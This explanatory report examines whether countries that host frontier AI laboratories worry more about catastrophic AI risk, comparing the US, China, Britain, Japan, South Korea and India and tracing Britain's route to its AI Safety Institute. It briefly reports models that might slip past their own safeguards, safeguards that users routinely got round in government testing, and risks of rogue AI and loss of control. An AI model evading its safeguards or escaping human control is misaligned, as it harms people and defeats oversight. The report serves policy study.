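# Do countries that host frontier AI laboratories worry more about catastrophic AI risk?

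## Which countries host frontier AI, and what counts as concern

The proximity hypothesis is that being close to the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models makes a country more concerned about catastrophic AI risk. It rests on the impression that much of the talk about AI escaping human control, or helping someone to kill on a mass scale, comes from people in the United States, Britain and China, which host the laboratories behind the world's strongest general-purpose models. Japan, South Korea and India have strong researchers and large technology industries but no laboratory of that rank, and their debates appear to focus more on growth and catching up. For example, Buzna (2026), in *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*, describes AI policy in Japan and South Korea as the successor to earlier drives to build up steel, petrochemicals and semiconductors.

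Whether host countries worry more about catastrophic AI risk depends partly on how "host" and "concern" are defined. Britain's best-known laboratory belongs to an American company, and South Korea plans to spend billions of dollars on a frontier model of its own, so either could be counted as a host or left out. A country's concern could mean that of its voters, researchers or ministers, whose views may differ.

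### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level rises quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the state of the art in March 2023, when it scored 126 on the Capabilities Index, a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many tests of AI models. In August 2025 the smallest version of GPT-5 scored 140. A frontier laboratory is an organisation that develops frontier models, and a host country is one where such a laboratory does its main development work. Most of these laboratories are companies, despite the name. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, counted 95 notable models for 2025, of which industry produced 87 and universities one.

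Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI. It covers misuse that causes mass casualties (for example, with an engineered pathogen), loss of human control over AI systems, and human extinction. It does not cover job losses, deepfakes or biased decisions, however serious. The vague unease about AI that many opinion polls measure does not count as concern about catastrophic risk.

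### Four measures of hosting

The simplest way to decide which country hosts a laboratory is to look at where it has its headquarters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based in the United States; DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are based in China. Google DeepMind runs its research from London, but Google bought the company in 2014 and the parent corporation is Californian. Statisticians differ in how they classify it. Stanford HAI credits Britain with one notable model in 2025, against 50 for the United States and 30 for China, and lists DeepMind's work under Google when it counts by organisation. Epoch AI's running count, with data to September 2025, lists 42 "large-scale" models for Britain and 45 for the whole European Union. The two counts use different periods and thresholds, but much of the gap probably depends on which country is credited with DeepMind's models.

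A country could have dozens of large-scale AI models and none near the frontier, so counts of these models are a poor measure of which countries host frontier AI. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) sets the threshold for a large-scale model at 10²³ arithmetic operations of training, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took five thousand times as many operations.

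A better measure is how close a country's best model comes to the world's best. On a strict reading of Epoch AI's index, the United States is the only host, because every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from there. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Stanford HAI (2026) describes a closer race, in which American and Chinese models have swapped first place several times since early 2025 and the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. On either account, China is close enough to count as "at or near" the frontier. Britain's position again depends on DeepMind. Its Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of the 152 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached a month later. The underlying data list Gemini under both the United States and Britain, so the United States is the sole host only if DeepMind's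 work counts as American.

France is the hardest to classify of the countries outside this group. In May 2025 the Paris company Mistral released a model that scored 135, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet seven months earlier and twelve points below OpenAI's month-old o3. DeepSeek had passed that score in January. Mistral is a serious developer that has been some way behind the frontier, and a generous definition of a frontier laboratory could include it.

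The countries differ most in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and 18% to everyone else. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that, as of May 2025, Japan, France and Germany played only marginal roles in AI clusters, despite having long led in scientific supercomputing. Using Epoch AI's database in August 2026, the writer Poleg attributed nearly all estimated training compute for frontier models to the United States and China. But ranking countries by chips would make China look further behind than its models are, because developers differ in how much capability they get from their compute. DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 with almost the same score on the Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used less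 than a fiftieth of the compute.

Legal power over the developer matters most for official concern, because a government that can order a laboratory to hold back a release has a reason to decide whether it should. The United States and China have laboratories, staff and owners within reach of domestic law. The United Kingdom has Google DeepMind's staff and offices, but its parent company in California has the final say over Gemini. The European Union's AI Act complicates this classification because it puts duties on general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. France therefore has some power, through the EU, over American laboratories that it does not host.

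### Countries trying to join

South Korea is the country closest to becoming a host of frontier AI. Stanford HAI counted five notable South Korean models for 2025, the third most of any country. LG AI Research made four of them, as many as DeepSeek. Few people would consider the two laboratories equals, so the number of notable models is a limited measure of a laboratory's standing.

The state is behind much of South Korea's effort. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, describes a programme that the government launched in June 2025 to build a national foundation model (a general model that others adapt to their own uses) with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Five teams entered, and three remained after two rounds of evaluation, which were LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. Money Today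 (2026) reported that in August 2026 the science ministry was considering a major restructuring because it judged the gap to the frontier to be significant. Motif Technologies, one of the eliminated teams, then objected that its model had the best score in the field. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG.

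The government responded by adding a second programme, which will put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a frontier model from March 2027. The older competition will continue and pick two finalists in February. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that most of the money will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and that the aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. The ministry is therefore aiming for the second rank of the frontier, and even that may be hard to reach. "Today's frontier and next year's frontier are different," the policy researcher Choi Kyoung-jin told Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. For now, South Korea remains a non-host country.

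Japan is also developing a domestic model, but more slowly. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the government has committed up to 1 trillion yen to it over five years, partly to rely less on American and Chinese technology. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda set up the developer, Noetra, with dozens of smaller investors. Noetra's computing centre, with about 27,500 Nvidia processors, should start operating in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). The model is meant more for robots and factories than to rival ChatGPT.

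India has start-ups such as Sarvam AI, which builds models for Indian languages, and Canada has Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses. Neither country has a frontier model, but both expect to host a lot of hardware. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists about 5 gigawatts of announced data centres in India and 3.6 in Canada. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. A data centre outside Mumbai that runs an American model gives India some leverage and adds to its electricity demand, but it doesn't bring the people who build the model to India, as hosting a laboratory would.

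The table compares the eight countries. Model counts for 2025 come from Stanford HAI, whose chart covers only selected places, so a country missing from it may still have produced models. Compute shares come from Epoch AI.

| Country | Main developers | Models near the frontier | Computing power | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | At the frontier; 50 notable models | 72% of capacity added since 2022 | Laboratories and owners |
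| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai | About seven months behind; 30 notable | About 10% | Laboratories and owners |
| Britain | Google DeepMind | At the frontier if DeepMind counts; 1 notable | Part of the remaining 18% | London operations, not the American owner |
| France | Mistral | Some way behind; 1 notable | Marginal in May 2025 | Mistral, and foreign models through EU law |
| Canada | Cohere | None; 1 notable | 3.6 gigawatts announced | Cohere |
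| South Korea | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif | None yet; 5 notable | 10,000 processors planned for the frontier project | Domestic teams |
| Japan | Noetra | None; not in the chart | 27,500 processors due in 2028 | Noetra |
| India | Sarvam AI and other start-ups | None; not in the chart | 5 gigawatts announced | Domestic start-ups |

The United States and China count as hosts in every column, unless hosting requires a place at the very top of the ranking, and Japan and India count as hosts in none. Britain is a host by location and talent, but much less so by ownership and hardware.

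### Whose concern, and how deep

Public concern is what the population thinks, usually measured by surveys. Expert concern is the view of AI researchers and laboratory staff. Official concern shows in government speeches, laws, testing institutes and budgets. These can diverge within one country, as they seem to in the United States. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yet in 2025, according to the introduction to Stanford HAI's AI Index, the United States shifted toward deregulation while Japan and South Korea each passed a national AI law. For those years, the United States would rank near the top if concern were measured by the warnings of laboratory heads, but below Japan and South Korea if it were measured by new national laws. Counting laws can also mislead, since an AI law may mainly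 promote industry, so what matters is whether a measure addresses catastrophic harm.

Agreement also differs from salience. Agreement is what people say when a pollster asks them about the risk, while salience is how readily the risk comes to mind or how high it ranks among other priorities. A person who has never considered whether AI could threaten humanity may well say yes when asked, but may list prices, crime and housing without mentioning AI when asked to name the most important problems facing the country. The distinction also applies to the other two levels. A researcher can put a sizeable probability on disaster in a questionnaire and spend no working time on it, and a government can sign a joint declaration that requires little of it.

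Agreement is also a weak measure for comparing countries, because people in different countries use survey scales differently. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) presents answers from more than 30 countries to eight statements about AI, some hopeful and some anxious, and Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement throughout. A low Japanese figure for worry may therefore reflect a general reluctance to agree with statements. In the same survey, nervousness about AI products rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country. That is a real change in mood, but the question did not ask about catastrophe, and respondents could have been thinking of their jobs.

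### What the hypothesis predicts

If the hypothesis holds among the public, Americans, Britons and Chinese should be more worried about catastrophic risk than Japanese, South Koreans and Indians. The difference should be clearest in salience, since a nearby laboratory ought to keep the subject in the news. It would count against the hypothesis if the three host populations were spread across the whole ranking, or if people in non-host countries expressed just as much worry on comparable questions.

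If being closer to frontier AI goes with greater concern, researchers in host countries should worry more than researchers in the same specialities elsewhere, and staff at frontier laboratories should worry more than nearby academics. A finding that laboratory staff worry less would count against this hypothesis, but it would need careful interpretation because people who expect disaster may refuse or leave such jobs.

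If governments that host frontier AI laboratories worry more about catastrophic risk, they should give it more money, staff and binding rules than other governments do, and do so earlier. Declarations that both groups sign can't show a difference between them. Strong measures by non-hosts such as Japan or South Korea would be evidence against the hypothesis, as would a host government losing interest in the risk while its laboratories push ahead.

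If countries that host frontier labs worry more about catastrophic AI risk, concern should rise with the degree of hosting. It should be highest in the United States, followed by China and Britain, then South Korea, then Japan and India. Researchers have to choose the measure of hosting before they see the results. Otherwise, a defender of the hypothesis could count Britain as a host if the British are worried and as an American outpost if they are not, and no result could refute it. The best two measures to combine are a lab's address and its nearness to the frontier, because together they track where people build the models. Even then, six countries are a small sample, and a confounder such as language or national wealth, which may vary with both hosting and concern, could produce the same ranking.

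Looking at timing can help with some of this. If concern in a non-host country rises while it still has no frontier laboratory, hosting cannot be the cause. The more likely cause would be exposure to what frontier models can do, through use, testing, incidents or news, wherever the models are made. There is already a hint of this in South Korea. Its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October 2026 that the country needed a frontier programme partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. Lee links the government's change of view to the arrival of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built in the United States.

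## The case that nearness to frontier development raises concern

No one appears to have stated the proximity hypothesis formally, with a definition of nearness and a testable prediction. Looser versions turn up in think-tank reports, newsletters and forum threads. The closest comes from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, which published a report on extreme AI risks in July 2026. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) quotes the think tank's explanation of why some countries avoid the subject: "the perception of risk varies depending on the level of AI development". The think tank also cites how far AI has spread commercially. This doesn't depend on where the laboratories are, since a country can use AI heavily without building any.

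Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a similar point after the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. *The Moving and the Still* (Ball, 2026) says that policymakers in almost every country decline to ask what superintelligent machines would mean for them, although "various Americans and even a few Brits" do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same summit that the "inside view" at the frontier laboratories was that the world is not prepared. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, opened the essay series *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) with the line "You can see the future first in San Francisco." All three take part in the American debate, which gives them some reason to think that its participants see furthest ahead.

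In *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, a thread on the forum LessWrong about making AI systems act as people intend, Yamakawa, a board member of Japan's AI Alignment Network, listed reasons for Japanese passivity about existential risk. Among them were that people in Japan underestimate how fast AI is advancing, and that other countries expect little of Japan because it has too small a presence in the technology and in risk strategy. But half of Yamakawa's reasons were cultural. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement*, observe that the United States and Britain dominate the conversation about AI safety, and they blame exclusion more than distance. Thailand and Vietnam, for example, were not at the first global AI safety summit.

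The strongest version of the argument is that a frontier laboratory changes what the people around it know (information), whom they talk to (people), what they can do about the risk (responsibility) and what they read in the news (publicity). These mechanisms could all operate at once, but they lead to different predictions, and some don't require a laboratory in the country.

### Information

A laboratory has a new model for weeks or months before the public does. Its staff test the model, so they are the first to find out if it can help someone make a virus or can slip past its own safeguards. They tell their managers and perhaps government testers, who brief ministers. People in San Francisco have therefore had time to worry about the model, and have moved on to the next one, before people in Tokyo or Delhi can use it.

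The British government founded an institution on this idea in 2023. Its overview of the body, *AI Safety Institute*, describes the mission as being to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the institute tested at least three frontier models before their launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. British and American officials jointly tested a version of Claude and found it better than any other model they had tried at software tasks that might speed up AI research. They also found that users could routinely get round its safeguards. But the test of Gemini Ultra found no significant new risk, so early access can also reassure people.

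If information is what raises concern, worry should follow the order in which people get access to it, from laboratory staff to government testers, then to the officials they brief, and finally to the public. Worry should also rise sharply after a striking test result, and the gap in concern between countries should narrow once a model is released to the public. Because the British institute often keeps its results private, its tests should raise concern more among ministers than among voters.

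Most of this requires access to models, which a country can negotiate without hosting the developer. Two of the three models that the British testers saw early came from companies in California, and the testers worked through a chat interface on the companies' own computers. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, Singapore, which has no frontier laboratory, joined Britain and the United States in a pilot of joint model testing in November 2024. Laboratory staff still have some advantage. According to TIME's profile of Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, most safety research still happens inside AI companies, partly because they guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that, with the access the institute then had, some experiments were possible only at the laboratories.

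It is less clear that information leads to worry. When AlphaGo, a program DeepMind built in London, beat the world champion at the board game Go, the result helped drive Chinese investment in advanced AI, according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The Chinese government saw an impressive capability and wanted it. Ball reports that the policymakers in Delhi had already heard the claims about superintelligence and chose to deny that the claims mattered. If that is right, showing them more test results may change little. But Ball was describing conversations at one summit, and probably few of the people there had tested an unreleased model themselves.

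### People

Laboratories hire safety researchers, who settle nearby. Some later leave for a government institute, a university or a think tank. Over time, a city with a laboratory acquires a group of people who are paid to think about how AI could go badly wrong. They know the subject and one another, so ministers and journalists turn to them when they need someone to explain a new model.

If concern spreads through people, it should cluster by city more than by country, weaken in places that researchers leave, and grow among officials after they hire from laboratories. It should be possible to trace these moves. This mechanism depends more on hosting a laboratory than the information mechanism does, because relocating researchers is harder than sharing test results. But a government or a charity can pay safety researchers to live in a city that has no laboratory.

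In Japan, where few people can get paid to work on AI safety, politicians and the general public have barely heard of existential risk from AI, according to Koskinen's *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*. Koskinen, who directs the volunteer group AI Safety Tokyo, knows about a dozen people who came to Japan, did independent safety research for six months, failed to find funding and left the field. An earlier appeal from the group on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, described mid-career members who wanted to work on safety but could not find openings in Japan. An annual conference that began in Tokyo moved to Oxford in 2026.

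This fits the people mechanism, but Koskinen was asking for money and blames the lack of funding, not the lack of a laboratory. Safety gatherings in Japan began in 2018 and became regular in 2023, with no frontier laboratory in the country. Experts can also visit from abroad. In May 2026 the British Embassy in Seoul hosted a discussion of the latest International AI Safety Report, which the British institute organised with a Korean research institute, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). A one-day event can inform officials, but it is a poor substitute for colleagues who work nearby.

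### Responsibility

A government that can order a developer to delay or withdraw a model has to decide when it would do so. This requires staff who study what could go wrong, and those staff then keep reminding ministers of the risks. A government with no such power gets much less from the same work, because it could not carry out a plan to restrain a company like OpenAI. On this account, officials in non-host countries may be just as intelligent and well informed as those in Washington and still have good reason to spend their time on other issues.

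If this mechanism operates, official concern should rise with a government's legal power over developers. It should be highest in the United States and China and noticeably lower in Britain. Measures are also likely to target developers, through testing before release or powers to halt training. Public concern need not differ between countries, since the public isn't responsible for contingency planning. The mechanism depends on power over developers, and hosting a laboratory is only one source of it. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) argues that countries with large markets can set safety conditions for any AI system sold there, wherever its developer is. The European Union already does something similar.

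A government responsible for developers below the frontier can be drawn towards other goals, such as helping them compete. South Korea is a small example. Its AI safety institute studies misuse and loss of control, but The Korea Times (2025) describes its role as supporting local AI companies by reducing risks that might hold back their global competitiveness. This role makes sense for a country whose companies are trying to catch up.

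The mechanism explains planning better than it explains worry. A country that can't stop a dangerous model has just as much to lose from it, and helplessness could make its officials more anxious. They might press for a treaty, as the Strategic Foresight Group does from India. Low spending on domestic controls would then considerably understate their concern.

### Publicity

The heads of frontier laboratories are well-known business figures in their home countries. When one of them warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, domestic newspapers report it and politicians respond, which prolongs the coverage. Abroad, the warning may get only a short news item. People in the host country therefore hear it more often, and from someone they are more likely to recognise.

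This should mainly affect the salience of AI risk. After a prominent warning, people in the host country should be quicker than people elsewhere to name AI as a threat without prompting, while answers to a direct question about whether AI is dangerous may hardly differ between countries. Catastrophic risk should also make up a larger share of AI coverage in host countries' newspapers than in newspapers elsewhere.

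Such coverage affected opinion in three online experiments that a University of Zurich team ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present-day harms such as disinformation. The catastrophic headlines raised worry about catastrophe, although people remained more worried about present harms. Because the researchers decided who saw which headlines, the effect can't be due to worried people seeking out worrying news. But all the participants lived in host countries, so the experiments don't show whether Indian or Japanese readers would react the same way. They also don't show how long the effect lasts.

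Publicity depends less than the other mechanisms on having a laboratory at home, or even access to a model, because it needs only news coverage. Altman gave his warning in person at the Delhi summit, and by Ball's account most of the people around him kept discussing small models and the spread of existing tools. A famous speaker evidently isn't enough to raise concern if the audience thinks the message serves American interests.

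### Britain, from DeepMind to the AI Security Institute

Britain is the most useful case because it has a world-class laboratory but little legal power over it, and its government became concerned. In the usual account, DeepMind made London a centre of AI, people there grew worried, and their worry led to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute. The documents provide better evidence that worry led to the summit and the institute than that DeepMind made London a centre of AI.

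Some experts in Britain were concerned about catastrophic AI risk early on. Demis Hassabis and two co-founders set up DeepMind in London in 2010. Ritchie and colleagues, who work at a research centre on AI governance, write that progress at companies such as DeepMind began to raise concern about catastrophic risks in the country around 2012. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about that danger.

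Concern about catastrophic AI risk took a long time to reach the British government. A House of Commons committee that studied AI in 2016 was worried about bias. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, mentioned "pink-eyed terminators" in a speech to the United Nations in 2019, but no policy followed directly. The National AI Strategy of 2021 left catastrophic risks to a section near the end. In July 2022 the government published a policy paper telling regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones. By then DeepMind had been based in Britain for twelve years, which suggests that hosting a laboratory is not enough on its own to worry a government.

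According to Ritchie and colleagues, the mood changed because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released from San Francisco in late 2022. In April 2023 the government set up a taskforce on frontier AI. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records their joint statement, which mentioned "existential threats". Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak asked the three why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration became public only on 30 May, so either Sunak knew about it in advance or these sources have merged two conversations. Three weeks after the meeting, Sunak told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us".

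That speech is the best-documented step in the argument. A head of government said publicly that laboratory leaders' warnings were a reason to act. This supports the publicity mechanism, or at least a private version of it in which the audience is a single politician. It is much weaker evidence that DeepMind's location mattered, because two of the three visitors ran American companies. Altman also met the leaders of Japan, India and South Korea between April and June 2023, so a country didn't need to host a frontier laboratory for its leader to hear from the head of one.

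At the Bletchley summit that November, the main risks delegates discussed included "rogue AI" and unexpected capabilities, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that Sunak turned the taskforce into the institute on the summit's second day, with Ian Hogarth staying on as chair. But the Lords committee had proposed a summit on the ethics of AI in 2018, before the fear arose, as a realistic role for a country that could not match American or Chinese investment. Diplomatic ambition may therefore explain Britain's hosting of the summit at least as well as DeepMind's presence does.

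The effect of nearness on hiring is clearer. The new UK AI Safety Institute hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would have been harder for a government in a city without laboratories. London was still not close enough, and the institute announced in its *Fourth progress report* that it would open an office in San Francisco.

Britain runs against the prediction about responsibility. It seems to have paid for expertise because it lacked authority over the leading companies. TIME put the institute's public funding at £100 million, around ten times the budget of its American counterpart, although Britain had "minimal jurisdiction" over those companies. When officials asked for the weights of the companies' models, the companies refused, and the officials dropped the request to keep relations friendly. Government insiders told TIME that Britain set up the institute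 anyway because democratic countries need to be able to audit and understand these systems if they hope to influence the main decisions about them.

In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, while Hogarth insisted that security had been its focus from the start. The institute continued its work on catastrophic misuse. However, the Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and a year later it had not put any in place.

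The British evidence better explains how the government could act so quickly in 2023 than why it wanted to. The government could hire researchers from DeepMind and the universities, and Hassabis was nearby. But its alarm came largely from an American product and from warnings that every government could hear.

### Did the concern come first?

The main objection to the proximity hypothesis is that causation could run the other way, because laboratories may have opened where worried people already lived, or worried people may have founded them. Much of the history fits this. Bostrom began running the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2005, five years before DeepMind existed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was the greatest risk of the century. Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that would build powerful AI for the benefit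 of humanity, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with safety as a stated priority. In the LessWrong thread on Japan, a participant dated the start of the American and British discussion to about ten years earlier, which would be before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

The objection is therefore strong for experts. American and British researchers talk a great deal about catastrophe, but this is poor evidence that laboratories made them worry, because some of the most worried people founded the laboratories. Legg, for example, would still have been a worried researcher in London if he had stayed in academia.

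The objection is weaker for governments. British officials showed little sign of fearing AI even in 2018, so official concern can't be why DeepMind chose London in 2010. But this doesn't prove that DeepMind caused the later concern. Strong universities and English-language networks could have produced both the laboratory and a worried government in 2023.

Concern about AI could also lead people to found labs whose products then raise concern further. People who feared AI helped found OpenAI, which released ChatGPT, and ChatGPT alarmed people who had never thought about the subject. Hosting would matter here only if the alarm was greater in the host country than abroad, and ChatGPT was available in much of the world within weeks.

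China offers a cleaner test than Britain or the United States. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Alibaba's AI work out of an online retailer, and neither began as a response to fear of AI. If Chinese concern rose as these companies approached the frontier, worried founders can't explain the rise, although ideas from abroad still could. In South Korea, concern may instead be leading to frontier development. The government justifies its frontier programme partly by cybersecurity threats, so if the programme succeeds, the country will have a frontier laboratory partly because it was already worried.

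## Rival explanations: dependence, economic priorities, networks and culture

South Korea's government wants its own frontier model partly because it fears what foreign models can do. If other governments react the same way, the proximity hypothesis is backwards, and the most worried countries should be those that use powerful models without controlling them. There are also other possible reasons why Americans and Britons talk more about catastrophe. Governments elsewhere may be too busy catching up, the worry may spread mainly through English-speaking institutions, or some cultures may be more at ease with machines. Most of these explanations would fit a finding that Americans worry more than the Japanese, so distinguishing between them requires evidence from other countries.

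### Dependence on foreign models

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about countries outside the race between America and China, makes the economic case for this view. In a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht argues that most countries without frontier models will by default bear all of AI's risks to their societies and get few of its benefits. Leicht's essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* gives some reasons. A government can tax frontier laboratories on its soil and compensate people who lose their jobs, but it can do little when its workers lose out to a foreign company. Misuse could also hit non-host countries first, because criminals target rich populations, and governments that pay less attention to AI may be slow to prepare.

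A recent incident showed how little control foreign users have. In June 2026, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) argue that a country like Sweden can either adopt foreign systems and give up control over how they are built and what values they contain, or limit their use and risk falling behind for good. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) summarises a note co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that describes this as a choice "between dependence and weakness".

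The argument also applies to extinction. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, points out that a country allied with an AI superpower has to trust the superpower not to kill everyone, and has little or no say in whether it does. The post therefore argues that most such countries have an interest in stopping anyone from building superintelligence. It proposes a treaty that would take effect once its members accounted for a fifth of both world population and world GDP, with trade restrictions and sanctions against anyone who continued development.

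Host countries, meanwhile, have economic and strategic interests to protect. Brookings cites an estimate that private investment in AI in the United States reached nearly $286 billion in 2025. Leicht describes American strategy as a bet on reaching very advanced AI first, so a worldwide slowdown would hurt the United States more than China. American officials who privately fear a catastrophe therefore have good reasons not to say so.

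There is some evidence that a country's position in AI also affects what its public wants. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Respondents in Britain, Germany, India, Brazil and South Africa favoured international over national rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The researchers compare this pattern to trade and environmental politics, where opinion tends to follow a country's competitive position. But the proposals were about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people who prefer national rules may still worry about AI.

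It's also far from obvious that host countries should feel safe. Revenue would do little to offset the harm if a government's own laboratories lost control of a system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model rivalry between superpowers and finds that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. Non-host countries' dependence is thus a reason for them to worry, but not much of a reason for hosts to relax. If hosts turn out to be less concerned, the difference is more likely to appear in official statements than in officials' beliefs.

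A bigger difficulty is that dependence mostly makes governments worry about high prices, a sudden loss of access or American pressure, which they can do without thinking about human extinction. A government afraid of losing access wants another frontier model in the world, preferably a domestic one, while a government afraid of losing control over AI wants such models to arrive more slowly. Leicht is mainly concerned with access and economic decline. The interview covers deals that would trade data centres for guaranteed access to American models, and a joint model that allied democracies could build for about $500 billion over four years. Leicht considers it nearly impossible to get the United States to agree to a pause.

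Governments can worry about both dependence on a few AI providers and catastrophic risk. In November 2026 Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement on relying too heavily on a few providers, and Norway announced that frontier AI safety would be its priority as chair of their digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Finland, Norway and Canada had already signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). No host country had signed when the Finnish president published it. Japan, South Korea and India, which also depend on foreign models, hadn't signed by then either, so dependence alone can't explain who signed.

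National laws are a poor measure of this kind of concern. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of places that have some influence in AI but no frontier developer, including the European Union, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers by law to evaluate their models. This could reflect indifference, but it could equally be a sensible response from governments that can neither license nor tax the companies. Leicht expects a worried government in this position to pay for defences instead. A fair test would therefore count emergency plans, treaty proposals, and spending on cyber and biological defences.

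Dependence and proximity make opposite predictions about concern, so they are easier to separate than most of the explanations here. Among countries with similar wealth and use of AI, dependence predicts more concern where people rely more on foreign models. It also predicts that an event like the June suspension will raise concern more abroad than in the United States, although a pollster would have to ask about catastrophe and access separately. South Korea may eventually provide a test, because if its frontier programme succeeds, proximity predicts that concern there will rise and dependence predicts that it will fall. The fall might be small, since a domestic model does not end dependence. Brookings notes that Japan's Noetra will remain exposed to American decisions through its Nvidia processors.

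### Economic priorities

Governments that are trying to catch up make this case themselves. Japan's AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, ties AI to industrial competitiveness and national security and warns that "Japan cannot afford to fall behind", in the translation quoted in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*. A minister who believes this may also believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. But the minister can act to help the country catch up, and can do very little about American and Chinese laboratories. On this account, officials show little concern about catastrophic risk because catching up is a higher priority, and better information would do little to change that.

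Competition between neighbours makes the ranking harder to change. An opinion piece in Taiwan News describes a collective action problem in which Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could each adopt strong safeguards, but each wants to become the third major power in AI and fears that strict rules would slow it down. Only South Korea, of the three, has a binding framework, and companies there have at least a year before penalties apply. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the lawyer Seth Hays wrote in Asia Times that Asian governments had focused on practical matters such as privacy and testing and had been cautious about more hypothetical harms. For example, no Asian country signed the summit's declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, while Singapore brought several projects for testing AI applications. Melbourne Asia Review's *How governments in Asia juggle the pros and cons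 of AI* describes Japan's light regulation as part of a wider Asian shift toward rules that favour innovation.

The economic-priorities explanation may just restate the proximity hypothesis, because countries that are catching up are by definition not at the frontier. Both explanations predict low official concern in Japan, South Korea and India, so evidence of low concern there can't decide between them. They differ about the cause. A briefing with alarming test results should worry Japanese officials if they are unconcerned because they are far from the laboratories, but it will not change their approach if they are unconcerned because growth comes first. Ball's observations in Delhi fit economic priorities slightly better, though the policymakers there may not have believed the claims about superintelligence.

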